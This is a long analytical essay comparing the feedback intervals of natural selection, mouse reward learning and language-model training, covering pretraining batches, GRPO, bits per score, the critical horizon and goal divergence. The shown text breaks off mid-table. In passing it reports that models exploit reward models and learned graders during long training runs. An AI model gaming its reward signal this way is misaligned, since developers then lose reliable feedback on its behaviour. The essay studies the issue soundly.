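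In Burke's reward experiments, the wait was always 1.25 seconds from the start of the tone, so the ratio and the interval rose together. An experimenter could test the two accounts against each other by making both the wait and the interval ten times as long. The ratio would stay the same, so on the ratio account the mice should need the same number of trials, whereas on Burke's rule they should need about a tenth as many.

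The two accounts normally make different predictions for the half-reward experiment. Leaving out half the rewards doubles the average interval between rewards, but it also halves the rate of reward during the tone, so the informativeness ratio does not change. The information account therefore normally predicts that mice need the same number of rewards, but Burke's mice needed half as many. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* replies that Burke's tone ended a second before the reward, and that the real cue was the silent gap. On unrewarded trials there is no reward to end the gap, so those trials do not count towards the rate of reward during gaps. The informativeness ratio then doubles, which fits the result. Repeating the experiment with a tone that lasts until the reward would test this reply, because the two accounts should then make different predictions.

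The information account also has a problem. A reviewer of *Information, certainty, and learning* pointed out that if animals learn an association once the evidence passes a threshold, their responses should build up more abruptly than the rats' did.

### What the mice imply for a serial scale

The number of feedback events is a poor guide to how much a brain has learned. The mice rewarded every minute received about ten times as many rewards as the mice rewarded every ten minutes, but gained no measurable advantage.

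Measuring feedback in bits does not explain how much more the ten-minute group learned per trial. On the information account, the information a tone gives about the timing of a reward is the logarithm of the ratio. The ratio was about 51 for the one-minute group and 483 for the ten-minute group, which gives 5.7 and 8.9 bits. The ten-minute group therefore got 1.6 times as many bits per tone but learned more than ten times as much per trial. Supporters of this account link the speed of learning to the ratio itself, not to its logarithm.

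A brain also has different feedback intervals for different kinds of reward. Mice in the chocolate-milk group received a reward about every three minutes, yet they learned about sugar water nearly as fast as they would have without the milk. For a person who eats three times a day and gets paid once a month, pooling food and money would greatly understate the interval for money. It is unclear how finely to divide rewards into kinds, since the mice confused two sweet drinks to some extent.

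Training time stayed roughly constant, at about an hour and a half. But a brain runs at a fairly steady speed, so any period of time also contains a nearly fixed number of serial steps. At 300 neuron switches a second, the rough upper limit for people, 90 minutes contains about 1.6 million steps. Converting the intervals from seconds to steps would move every point on the logarithmic plot sideways by the same distance and leave the slope at −1.06. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment whether learning depends on elapsed time or on the number of steps.

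One step-based explanation is that mice mentally replay the tone and reward during the pause, so longer pauses give them more practice. Burke and colleagues doubt this, because tones that came ten times as often should have crowded out the replays, yet learning did not suffer. They concede that replay could favour rewarded experiences. If it does, replay might be how a brain carries out the backward learning that ANCCR describes, and the mice would be making inner updates throughout the pause.

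### Changing the speed of the brain

To separate the effects of elapsed time and serial steps, an experimenter needs to change a brain's speed. This is possible in cold-blooded animals, because their body temperature follows their surroundings and many biological processes run about twice as fast when it rises by 10°C. Suppose fish learn a cue in 90 minutes of training, and warming them by 10°C doubles the speed of their neurons. With the same intervals between rewards, the warmed fish should need 45 minutes if learning depends on serial steps, but still 90 if it depends on elapsed time. The experimenter would also have to consider that the eligibility trace may fade faster in warmed fish, so that a reward one second after the cue comes too late.

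Several studies have come close to this experiment. Neale, Klinger and Agranoff (1973), in *Temperature-Dependent Consolidation of Puromycin-Susceptible Memory in the Goldfish*, trained goldfish at 20°C to avoid a shock, then injected puromycin, a drug that disrupts new memories by blocking protein production. A week later, fish injected 90 minutes after training scored 2.84 points below expectation on a ten-trial test, while fish that had spent those 90 minutes at 30°C scored only 1.46 points below. Cooling fish to 4.5°C for a day kept their memories vulnerable for longer, although the cold itself also made them perform worse. The time a goldfish needs to stabilize a memory therefore depends on temperature. But all the fish were trained at the same temperature, so the study does not show whether temperature changes how much they learn from each shock.

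In *Elevated temperature enhances task performance by improving cognitive abilities in common rudd*, Sysiak, Babkiewicz and colleagues (2025) measured learning more directly by letting groups of rudd, a freshwater fish, search a row of connected tanks for food in daily one-hour sessions at 16°C or 26°C. Over the first three sessions, the warmer fish improved between 1.0 and 2.1 times as fast from day to day as the cooler fish, depending on the distance to the food and whether experienced fish were present. In earlier work on zebrafish, the same 10°C increase made learning 1.6 to 2.3 times as fast. These figures somewhat favour steps over clock time, since the ratio would be 1 if learning depended only on clock time. However, the warmer rudd also swam about 1.5 times as fast and reached the food sooner, which gave them more time to learn where it was.

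Temperature changes more than a brain's speed. *Cold and lithium delay forgetting of olfactory memories in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Landschaft-Berliner, Goldstein and colleagues) reports that cold made worms keep certain memories of smells more than eight times as long, but the effect disappeared in worms that had adapted to the cold. Slower chemistry alone would have affected both groups. People are even harder to test this way. In *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines*, participants found the warm condition hard, and some may have lost concentration.

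Natural variation in the brain's pace may offer a cleaner test, because the clock interval and body temperature would stay the same. Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2015), in *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments*, recorded from the striatum while rats judged whether intervals were long or short. Activity there moved through its usual sequence faster when a rat judged an interval as longer, and slower when it judged one as shorter. An experimenter could make similar recordings during the pauses in Burke's task, then check whether mice learn more from a reward when the activity before it has run fast.

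## Gradient training: from one token per signal to whole tasks per signal

Feedback is easier to count in a neural network than in a brain, because training software controls every change to the parameters. In pretraining, the model gets a score for every token it predicts, while in reinforcement learning it may write a hundred thousand tokens before it gets a score.

### A pretraining update

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes the training of six open models. The largest has 375 billion parameters. Each of its pretraining updates used 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 33.6 million tokens in total.

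The error at each position in the text is

−log₂ p

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that it considered 50% likely costs 1 bit, and one that it considered 12.5% likely costs 3. The software averages the errors over all 33.6 million positions and makes a single change to the parameters.

The model handles these positions in parallel. To predict token 5,000, it reads the first 4,999 tokens of the real text instead of its own earlier predictions, so no prediction depends on another. The reasoning before each update is therefore one forward pass through the model's 61 layers.

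Pretraining took 450,000 updates and 15.1 trillion tokens. Four smaller models in the same family each took 1.1 million updates, with 19.9 million tokens per update. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) was trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million. At the maximum batch size, that would take about 350,000 updates, but the actual number was higher because early batches were smaller.

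### One score for a whole attempt

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. For each update, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or 512 attempts in all. An attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 after update 8,200. A program rewarded correct final answers and use of the required format, but did not assess the reasoning.

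The training algorithm, GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. An attempt with score r gets the weight

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 scores. Suppose one attempt is right and scores 1, while the other 15 are wrong and score 0. The right attempt gets a weight of 3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. The update then pushes up the probability of everything in the right attempt, including any mistakes the model made and later corrected, and slightly pushes down the probability of the wrong attempts. If all 16 fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of 10%, this happens with about 19% of problems.

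In a network with 61 layers, an attempt of 65,536 tokens passes through about 4 million layers in sequence before it is scored, compared with 61 in pretraining. R1-Zero also had far fewer updates than pretraining, 10,400 in total. These raised its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Some of this feedback reached a model that had already changed since writing the attempts. DeepSeek had R1-Zero write 8,192 attempts at a time and trained it on them in 16 batches, so its parameters had changed 15 times before it learned from the last batch. Developers of agents, which use tools as well as write text, often accept even more delay. *GLM-5* (2026) explains that chips would sit idle if training had to wait for the slowest attempts. GLM-5's developers therefore ran writing and training separately, and corrected for the differences between the version of the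 model that wrote an attempt and the version that learned from it.

### How long episodes have become

An agent's episode consists of turns. In each turn, the agent typically writes something and calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, then reads the result. *VSearcher* (2026) describes the training of a search agent that also handles images. *ToolAnchor* (2026) covers agents that use tools more generally, and *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a model that solves mathematics problems with the help of Python programs. Their limits differ widely:

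| Source | Date | Longest episode | Episodes per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, for R1-Zero | January 2025 | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 | 512 |
| *VSearcher* | March 2026 | 30 tool calls and about 30,000 tokens | 256 |
| *ToolAnchor* | July 2026 | 100 turns | 512 |
| *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* | July 2026 | 128,000 tokens | 128 |

In *Li²SAO* (2026), coding agents had up to 300 turns and an hour for each episode. Their context, the text a model can take into account at one time, held 128,000 tokens. Software compressed the context as the episode went on, so an episode could involve more text than that.

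The highest token limits have grown about fourfold since R1-Zero began training, but a typical episode can be much shorter than the limit. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives typical lengths in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000.

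The leading companies rarely publish such figures for their own training. When METR tested o3, it allowed the model about 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined. Ord guesses that about a million were output, and infers that a company training on tasks of this kind would need episodes of over a million tokens. A million tokens is about eight times the longest limit in the table.

The number of updates can be very small. *Orchard* (2026) reports a run in which a coding agent made 64 attempts per update for 150 updates. Each attempt scored +1 if the code passed every test and −1 otherwise. The agent had first learned to imitate a stronger model, and it then received only 9,600 scores during reinforcement learning.

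### Why larger batches do not replace updates

Developers with a fixed amount of text can make many updates with small batches or fewer updates with large ones. The gradient from a batch of B tokens is the true gradient plus a random error whose variance is proportional to 1/B. While the error dominates, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates needed. Once the error is small, a larger batch gives almost the same gradient, and the model still has to make its updates one after another.

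The critical batch size, B_c, marks the change between these two regimes. In a standard approximation, the number of updates needed to reach a given performance is

S = S_min × (1 + B_c/B)

where S_min is the number that would be needed with perfect gradients. The number of tokens is S × B, or S_min × (B + B_c). If S_min is 100,000 and B_c is 10 million tokens, the choices look like this:

| Tokens per batch | Updates | Total tokens |
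|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,100,000 | 1.1 trillion |
| 10 million | 200,000 | 2 trillion |
| 100 million | 110,000 | 11 trillion |

Going from the second row to the third cuts the number of updates by less than half but uses more than five times as much text. A larger population has a similar effect in natural selection, where more carriers of a gene make its advantage easier to detect but hardly shorten the response time.

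*K2-Horizon* describes this choice for its largest model. The developers first planned batches of 67 million tokens, then tested scaled-down versions on three sizes of small model. Halving the batch, which doubled the number of updates for the same text, lowered the final training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%. On text outside the training set, the loss fell by 1.1% and 0.4% for two of the sizes and rose by 0.1% for the third. The developers halved the planned batch for the large model, raising the number of updates from 225,000 to 450,000.

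Batch size affects the three candidate measures differently. A larger batch supplies more information per update but doesn't change the length of the chain of thought before the update. A model that makes 512 attempts in parallel does no more serial reasoning than a model that makes one.

### Preference training has two intervals

No program can check whether a letter of condolence is good. For such tasks, developers usually collect comparisons between pairs of answers and train a reward model on them to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then scores the language model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

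This creates one feedback interval inside another. The language model gets scores from the reward model at every update, but the reward model gets new judgments only when the developers collect more comparisons and retrain it. For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek used 66,000 comparisons made by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair four times. R1's last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 updates and used the preference scores only in the final 400, because using them for longer could lead the model to exploit the reward model's errors. If each update again used 512 attempts, R1 wrote about 205,000 attempts in those 400 updates, and fixed rules scored some of them. The feedback interval is one update if the reward model's scores count as feedback, but at least 400 updates if only new judgments count.

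Each comparison carries at most one bit, so 66,000 comparisons provided the reward model with at most 66,000 bits about the judge's preferences, even though its scores can have many decimal places. Any other information in the model about good answers came from its earlier training.

In *DeepSeek-V4*, the language model itself acts as the judge. It writes an evaluation based on a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other abilities, so the judge no longer stays fixed while the model changes. This method needs very few human annotations, so feedback from people remains rare.

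### How many bits a score carries

A pass-or-fail score carries its maximum of one bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If a share p of attempts pass, the average information per score is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

When 10% of attempts pass, a score carries 0.47 bits on average. A success carries 3.3 bits because it is rare, but the other 90% of attempts fail, and each failure carries only 0.15 bits. When 1% pass, the average is 0.08 bits. These figures don't depend on how long the attempts are.

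Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining, because the context makes most tokens fairly predictable. At that rate, one update of the largest model in *K2-Horizon* could supply about 100 million bits. At one bit each, the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's whole training would supply about 5% of that. An attempt of 10,000 tokens supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an attempt of a million tokens supplies at most 0.000001.

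John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the MNIST experiment, and colleagues tested a consequence of this in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. LoRA is a cheap way to train a large model further. It leaves each matrix of parameters W unchanged and learns a correction to it,

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a constant and B and A are two thin matrices with few parameters. Their width, the rank, sets how much the correction can store. In supervised training, where every token carries a signal, corrections of low rank fell behind full training once they ran out of capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a correction of rank 1 did as well as full training.

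The bit count explains the difference. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so it supplied at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 correction for that 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters, more than enough to store them. The result fits the theory well, but it shows only that the model needed little storage, which could have other causes.

Bit counts set an upper limit on how much a model can learn. Ord points out that a model may learn much less than this limit allows, and that much of what pretraining teaches is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning can still produce great skill at the tasks it covers, but that the shortage of information limits how broadly the skill extends.

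*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why reinforcement learning can bring clear gains in as few as ten updates, which pretraining could never do. It argues that the single bit from a score is about exactly what the developers want, while nearly all the bits in pretraining are about things other than the task. A few bits are enough if pretraining has already brought the model close to the desired behaviour, but they could not teach it a language from scratch.

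As further evidence, the essay notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, although imitation provides a signal on every token. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the model wrote those attempts itself. The only new information in them is which ones passed, and reinforcement learning uses that too.

### When the outcome no longer identifies a good early step

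A single score also gives little help in working out which part of a long attempt deserved it. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, derives how quickly the problem grows with length. Imagine two versions of an attempt that differ only at step t, which is sound in one version and contains an error in the other. Let Δ² measure how easy it is to tell the versions apart immediately after that step. Later steps blur the difference, because a good start can still go wrong and a bad one can recover. If each step preserves at most a fraction η of the difference, then after H − t further steps, when the score arrives, what remains is at most

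η^(H−t) × Δ²

The number of scored attempts needed to detect the difference is inversely proportional to this quantity, so it grows exponentially with the distance from step t to the end. With n attempts, the outcome can reveal whether a step was good only if the step lies within roughly

ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps of the end. This distance is the critical horizon. For a million attempts with Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, it is about 110 steps, and doubling the number of attempts adds fewer than seven. The value of η matters far more. The horizon falls to 32 steps at η = 0.7, and by the same formula it rises to about 1,150 at η = 0.99.

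Several attempts from the same starting point help only a little, because their outcomes are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, any number of attempts is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones, or ten when ρ is 0.1. Checking intermediate steps helps much more, because each check restarts the decay.

The number of attempts in this result is an effective horizon much like Cotra's. It grows exponentially with distance, whereas the data requirement in the MNIST experiment grew only linearly with the horizon. A step here is a unit of content, such as one claim in a proof, so 110 steps can cover thousands of tokens. The result assumes that every step blurs the difference by some minimum amount. If later steps cannot repair an early mistake and rarely go wrong themselves, η is close to 1 and the horizon is long.

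R1-Zero learned from attempts of many thousands of tokens. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns evidence about one step at one position, because a network uses the same parameters at every position. If checking a calculation improves the result near the end of an attempt, where the outcome is informative, the model may learn the habit there and apply it at the beginning too.

### Denser signals

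Process rewards grade the steps of the reasoning as well as the outcome. If a grader marks each of 100 steps right or wrong, an attempt can yield up to 100 bits instead of one. But how developers combine the marks matters. Emadi gives the example of a model that gets each step right 99% of the time. In a 100-step proof it averages 99 correct steps, so adding up the marks would give it a nearly perfect score, but the whole proof is correct only 37% of the time.

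DeepSeek decided against using learned graders of either steps or outcomes to train R1-Zero's reasoning. Its researchers had found that models exploit such graders in long training runs, and retraining the graders takes a lot of computation.

On-policy distillation provides a signal on every token without grading anything as right or wrong. The student model writes an attempt, and a teacher model reads it and gives its own probabilities for each next token. The difference at one position is

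Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x)/t(x)]

where q(x) is the student's probability for token x, t(x) is the teacher's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the student gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20% while the teacher gives each 50%, the difference is 0.28 bits. Training reduces it. In *DeepSeek-V4*, this method replaced a stage of reinforcement learning that mixed many kinds of task. The student learned from more than ten teachers, each a specialist in some field.

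Distillation multiplies the information in each update, but it doesn't change the number of reasoning steps before the update because the student still writes its attempt first. The teachers had learned their specialities partly through reinforcement learning, so a student that copies them closely may pick up whatever habits that training produced.

### Episodes that adjust their own length

Developers can also end episodes early once they stop being useful. *Elastic Horizon* tested agents trained with fixed limits of between 10 and 80 turns. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, a small model's best score in eight tries rose from about 17% with 10 turns to about 60% with 30. Raising the limit as far as 60 turns brought no further gain. On a second set of tasks, the plateau ran from 20 to 50 turns.

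They then let the limit adapt during training. After each update, the program finds the length that 90% of the last 100 successful episodes stayed within, adds ten turns to get a target, and moves the limit a tenth of the way towards it. If the limit is 50 and that length is 20, the target is 30 and the new limit is 48. The limit settled within the plateau whether it started at 10 or 50 turns. A larger model trained this way solved 77.9% of AppWorld tasks on average, compared with 65.8% under a fixed limit of 50, and used up to 25% fewer tokens per update.

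Returns diminish similarly when a finished model works on long tasks. In *DeskCraft* (2026), Kimi K2.6 completed 17.0% of desktop-computer tasks within 25 steps, 34.3% within 100 and 35.7% by step 181. It completed no more after step 200, although it could continue to 300. A longer limit therefore does not always mean more useful reasoning between scores. With an adaptive limit, the feedback interval also changes during training, so one figure cannot describe the whole run.

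### Does a long chain of thought resemble a lifetime?

Long chains of thought have led some people to ask whether AI is now approaching the situation Pope described, in which a powerful inner learner runs without supervision. The model takes a huge number of serial steps without correction before it receives a score, which may depend only on the answer. On this view, evolution is a better analogy for a reasoning model than for a model that only predicts text.

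One reply is that training, unlike selection, can use what happened during the episode. The software computes the gradient partly from the model's chain of thought, so even a single score at the end changes the probability of particular sentences. Developers can also score the reasoning. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek gave R1 an extra reward for keeping its chain of thought in one language, which slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek's safety reward model scored both the reasoning and the answer, while its helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary.

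This reply depends on developers' choices and on whether they can read the reasoning. R1-Zero's training imposed no requirements on the content of its reasoning. If future models reason in internal numbers because words work poorly for some problems, developers will find the steps much harder to judge and may have to rely on outcomes.

A second reply is that the weights persist from one episode to the next. A baby inherits genes but none of its parents' memories, whereas a model starts each episode with the results of all its earlier training, including what it learned about human values from text. One chain of thought is therefore more like an afternoon in a life than a whole life. If the lifetime is all the episodes in a training run, the outer process is the developers' choice of training methods, as in the commenter's pairing from 2024. But persistence does not guarantee good goals, because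 a model can know what people value without pursuing it, and bad habits also persist.

The analogy also fails because an ordinary language model makes no inner updates during an attempt, however long, while by Pope's figures a brain makes more than a billion per generation.

Learning from context makes the count of zero inner updates less clear-cut. Suppose a coding agent tries a command, gets an error message and uses a different command for the next 200 turns. The lesson is stored in the context and in the numbers the network has computed from it. If those numbers counted as parameters, every new token would be an inner update, and an episode of 128,000 tokens would contain 128,000 updates. How long the lesson lasts depends on the design. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* have room for a million tokens of context and keep all their reasoning while they work with tools, but in ordinary conversation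 they discard earlier reasoning whenever the user sends a new message. Once a lesson disappears from the context, the model loses it unless a later training update uses the text that contained it.

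## The three systems on one scale

A feedback event is one generation for natural selection, one reward for a brain, and one update for a neural network. The table below shows what happens between consecutive events.

| System | Calendar interval | Reasoning steps | Inner updates | Information per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | 20 to 30 years | 1 to 30 billion | 1 to 30 billion | 1 to 600 bits |
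| Lifetime learning | 30 seconds to 1 hour | 60 to 120,000 | 60 to 120,000 | 1 to 9 bits |
| Pretraining | 17 to 29 seconds | 1 forward pass | 0 | 100 to 280 million bits |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 1 minute to 3 hours | 10,000 to 1 million tokens | 0 | 64 to 2,880 bits |

The first two rows assume that a brain takes between 2 steps a second (Pope's figure) and 33 (the fastest plausible cognitive cycle). A brain thinks and changes at the same time, so both columns show the same count. The second row is especially rough because it combines reward intervals from Burke's mice with step rates estimated for people.

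The interval for pretraining is illustrative and assumes that the 450,000 updates of the largest model in *K2-Horizon* took three to five months. Some intervals for reinforcement learning have been measured. R1-Zero's training took about 198 hours, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, or 69 seconds per update. *Miles v0.1* (Chen, Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 263 seconds per update for a model with 744 billion parameters trained on command-line tasks. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports a mean of 28 minutes per update for agents trained on AppWorld's simulated apps. The top of the range, almost three hours, is the time an attempt of a million tokens would take at 100 tokens a second. Ord infers, in the essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that leading companies need attempts of that length. Attempts in published work are shorter, though *QUEST* (2026)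 describes training a research agent on some of more than 200,000 tokens.

An attempt can contain more tokens than serial steps. The search attempts in *K2-Horizon* reach 62,000 tokens, but the model writes only about 10,000 of them and reads most of the rest in parallel.

The last column gives upper limits. For reinforcement learning they allow one bit per attempt, with 64 attempts per update in Chen's run and 2,880 in the AppWorld run. For evolution, the low figure is the one bit per generation that Yudkowsky proposed for mammals in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. The high figure follows from a scenario of Hledík and colleagues, in which selection fills a tenth of the human genome's capacity in about a million generations. With an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of selection of 0.03 bits, their limit is

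2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation

They think human evolution was probably slower than this, because some selection was strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

### From a calendar gap to a serial gap

If the model writes 100 tokens a second, an attempt of 30,000 tokens lasts 300 seconds. Both the speed and the length are illustrative. A generation of 20 years lasts about 630 million seconds, which is 2.1 million times as long, or a difference of 6.3 orders of magnitude.

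In serial steps, the attempt has 30,000 and the generation has 1.26 billion at Pope's rate. The ratio falls to 42,000, or 4.6 orders of magnitude. In general,

serial ratio = calendar ratio × (brain steps per second / tokens per second)

so the conversion shrinks every gap between a brain and this model by the same factor of 50. A faster brain leaves more of the gap in place. At 8 steps a second, the exchange rate between human time and written tokens based on the tests by Ward and colleagues, the serial gap is 5.2 orders. The results for a longer attempt are as follows:

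| Gap in orders of magnitude | 30,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Serial steps, brain at 2 a second | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Serial steps, brain at 8 a second | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Serial steps, brain at 33 a second | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Even at 2 steps a second, closing the gap completely would require a single attempt of 1.26 billion tokens, or 146 days of continuous generation before the first score.

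A hundred tokens a second is probably too high an estimate for training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on answers of up to 32,000 tokens, with each batch taking about 1,000 seconds. If the longest answer took all of that time, the model wrote about 32 tokens a second. At that speed, the calendar gap for a 30,000-token attempt drops to 5.8 orders of magnitude, while the serial gap stays at 4.6.

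### Five months against fifty years

The commenter in the 2024 exchange guessed that an AI does more serial thinking and learning in five months than a person does in fifty years.

For thinking, the guess is wrong at 100 tokens a second, though not by much. Five months is about 13 million seconds, so one uninterrupted stream produces 1.3 billion tokens. A fifty-year life contains 3.2 billion steps at 2 a second or 12.6 billion at 8 a second, 2.4 to 10 times as many.

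Fifty years is 120 times as long as five months, so the model's horizon contains more serial steps only if it writes more than 120 tokens in the time a brain takes one step. The threshold is 240 tokens a second against the slower brain, at 2 steps a second, and 960 against the faster one, at 8. If only the brain's 16 waking hours a day count, the thresholds fall to 160 and 640. For a brain taking 33 steps a second around the clock, the threshold is nearly 4,000 tokens a second.

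One way of reaching such speeds makes the count less clear. In *Miles v0.1*, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them together in one forward pass. The large model makes fewer passes per token, so some of the extra speed adds no serial computation by the large model.

The guess is much less accurate for training. An illustrative run of 10,000 updates, each on attempts of 30,000 tokens, has a serial length of 300 million tokens, less than a tenth of the lowest figure for a life. R1-Zero's run had about as many updates but a much shorter serial length, because the model wrote new attempts only once every 16 updates, for a total of 650 rounds. Even if an attempt in every round had reached the token limit, the serial length would have been about 26 million tokens.

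Longer attempts could make up the difference, but not within five months. With 10,000 updates, attempts would have to average about 316,000 tokens to match the slower brain, and generating those tokens alone would take a year at 100 tokens a second.

Pretraining adds very little serial computation. The 450,000 forward passes in *K2-Horizon* make a chain as long as fifteen attempts of 30,000 tokens each. Each update also needs a backward pass through the layers to compute the gradient, which roughly doubles the chain's length.

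The commenter also mentioned learning, for which the natural unit is the update. Suppose a model makes 450,000 updates in pretraining and another 10,400 in reinforcement learning, as many as R1-Zero did. A brain making 2 updates a second makes 3.2 billion in fifty years, about 6,900 times as many as the model. The ratio in calendar time was only 120. Counting serial steps instead of years therefore widens the gap for learning from 2.1 orders of magnitude to 3.8, whereas the commenter had expected it to shrink or even reverse.

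The model trains on far more language than a person encounters. At Grimmer's figure of 20,000 words a day, a person takes in about 365 million words in fifty years. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, roughly 40,000 times as many, but it processed nearly all of them in parallel.

### Where the order changes

Evolution comes first in the table on calendar time, reasoning steps and inner updates. Below it, the order depends on the measure. Compare a mouse that waits ten minutes between rewards with a model that writes for five minutes before its score:

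| Measure | Mouse | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar interval | 600 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Reasoning steps, brain at 8 a second | 4,800 | 30,000 |
| Inner updates, brain at 2 a second | 1,200 | 0 |

The mouse has a longer feedback horizon than the model when measured in clock time or updates, but a shorter one when measured in serial steps of computation. More precise measurements would not settle which horizon is longer, because the answer depends on the unit.

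The systems group differently when compared by the information in each update. An update in R1-Zero's training could carry at most 512 bits, close to the 600 bits per generation in Hledík and colleagues' scenario. Pretraining, with hundreds of millions of bits, is far from both. Outcome-based reinforcement learning therefore belongs next to evolution for someone who thinks scarce feedback lets goals drift, but next to pretraining for someone more worried about an inner learner that rewrites itself unsupervised, because reinforcement learning and pretraining both have zero inner updates.

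Evolution's lead in reasoning steps is less secure than its lead in updates because it depends on how finely steps are counted. By the larger hand count for Gemma 3 1B, each token takes about 4,490 gates in sequence. A 30,000-token attempt therefore takes 135 million steps, about a ninth of the brain's 1.26 billion updates in a generation. A million-token attempt takes 4.5 billion steps, which is more than the brain's total for a generation, but only because the model's steps are counted much more finely than the brain's.

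### Should parallel copies count?

The AppWorld run in *Explore More, Drift Less* made 90 updates. For each update, the agent attempted each of 90 tasks 32 times, for a total of 259,200 attempts. The attempts averaged about 11,000 tokens, so the agent wrote about 2.8 billion tokens, more than twice the number of updates a brain makes in a generation. But a chain of 90 average attempts, one per update, is only about a million tokens long. The total is 2,880 times larger because each update used 2,880 attempts.

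The shorter count is the right one for the feedback horizon. The horizon is meant to measure how far a line of thought can run before something corrects it, and an attempt cannot build on what another attempt is working out at the same moment. If we added up the model's 2,880 attempts, a fair comparison would also add up updates across people for natural selection, which come to 12.6 trillion for 10,000 people.

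The copies do have an effect. Cutting the attempts per task from 32 to 8 in the AppWorld run, with the same number of updates, lowered the result by 16.4 points. As the paper notes, the smaller run also had only a quarter of the data. The experiment did not include 8 attempts on four times as many tasks, so the loss may come from having fewer attempts per task or fewer attempts in total.

Within limits, parallel attempts can also replace updates. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a model learns about the same amount per attempt at different batch sizes if the learning rate rises with the square root of the batch size. Doubling the batch then halves the number of updates needed. In one test with the learning rate unchanged, doubling the batch raised the number of attempts needed by 67%, so updates fell by only about 17%.

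Extra hardware can't finish a long attempt sooner by splitting it up. *PipelineRL* (2025) notes that a single long answer can take several minutes to write, and that adding chips brings diminishing returns because each chip has too few answers to work on efficiently. In *Miles v0.1*, where updates overlap with attempts, an attempt could last an hour, long enough for about 14 updates at the median pace. The interval between updates was then much shorter than the delay before the slowest attempts got their scores. The reasoning steps in the table are those taken during that delay.

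Copies that exchange results are a harder case, since one can continue from another's work. *K2-Horizon* includes coding sessions in which a parent agent could hand part of a job to a child agent and wait for its report. The 908 parent sessions average about 74,000 tokens, and the 2,133 child sessions, about 2.3 per parent, average about 30,000. An average job therefore forms a chain of about 145,000 tokens if the children work one after another, or about 104,000 if they work side by side. Both figures overstate the number of serial steps because the sessions include text that the agents only read. The count should follow the longest path through the exchange of reports and exclude whatever ran in parallel with it.

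By the same rule, running more copies does not make the commenter's guess correct. A chain written at 100 tokens a second can be no longer than 1.3 billion tokens after five months, however many copies there are and however well they cooperate. If total thinking counted instead of chain length, three to ten independent streams would be enough to match one life.

### What the common scale can compare

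The scale is most useful where the gap between systems is much larger than the uncertainty in the units. On any of the counts above, a generation contains far more serial steps than a 30,000-token attempt. A brain also changes itself many times over a generation, while an ordinary language model makes no changes to its parameters during an attempt. If the context counted as parameters, the model would make 30,000 changes, still more than four orders of magnitude below the figure for a generation.

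The scale cannot rank the serial computation a brain does between rewards against what a model does between scores, because the two ranges overlap and the brain's depends on which rewards are grouped together. The columns also cannot be combined into one number, because there is no way to convert between tokens, changes to synapses and bits. Even two equal entries in the same column may have little in common. The 600 bits of a generation describe which genes did well in a particular place and time, while the 512 bits of an R1-Zero update record which answers a program accepted.

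## Why a longer horizon might pull goals away from their target

A count of serial steps would be useful for AI safety if it predicted goal divergence, the gap between what a system pursues and what its feedback selected for. Researchers can measure that gap in at least three ways. They can score the system on the true target under training conditions, score it on the same target after conditions change, or set up a choice where the target conflicts with a proxy (a measurable stand-in for it) and see which one the system follows.

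The results can disagree. Imagine two robots that are supposed to pick only ripe apples. In the training orchard, nearly all ripe apples are red and nearly all unripe ones are green. One robot has learned to pick red apples. The other squeezes each apple to find out whether it is ripe, but its sensor is imprecise, especially in the cold. The robots then move to a cold orchard where one red apple in ten is unripe. Finally, in warm weather, each robot chooses between a red unripe apple and a green ripe one. With invented figures, the results might be:

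| Test | Colour robot | Squeezing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unripe apples among those picked, training orchard | 1% | 5% |
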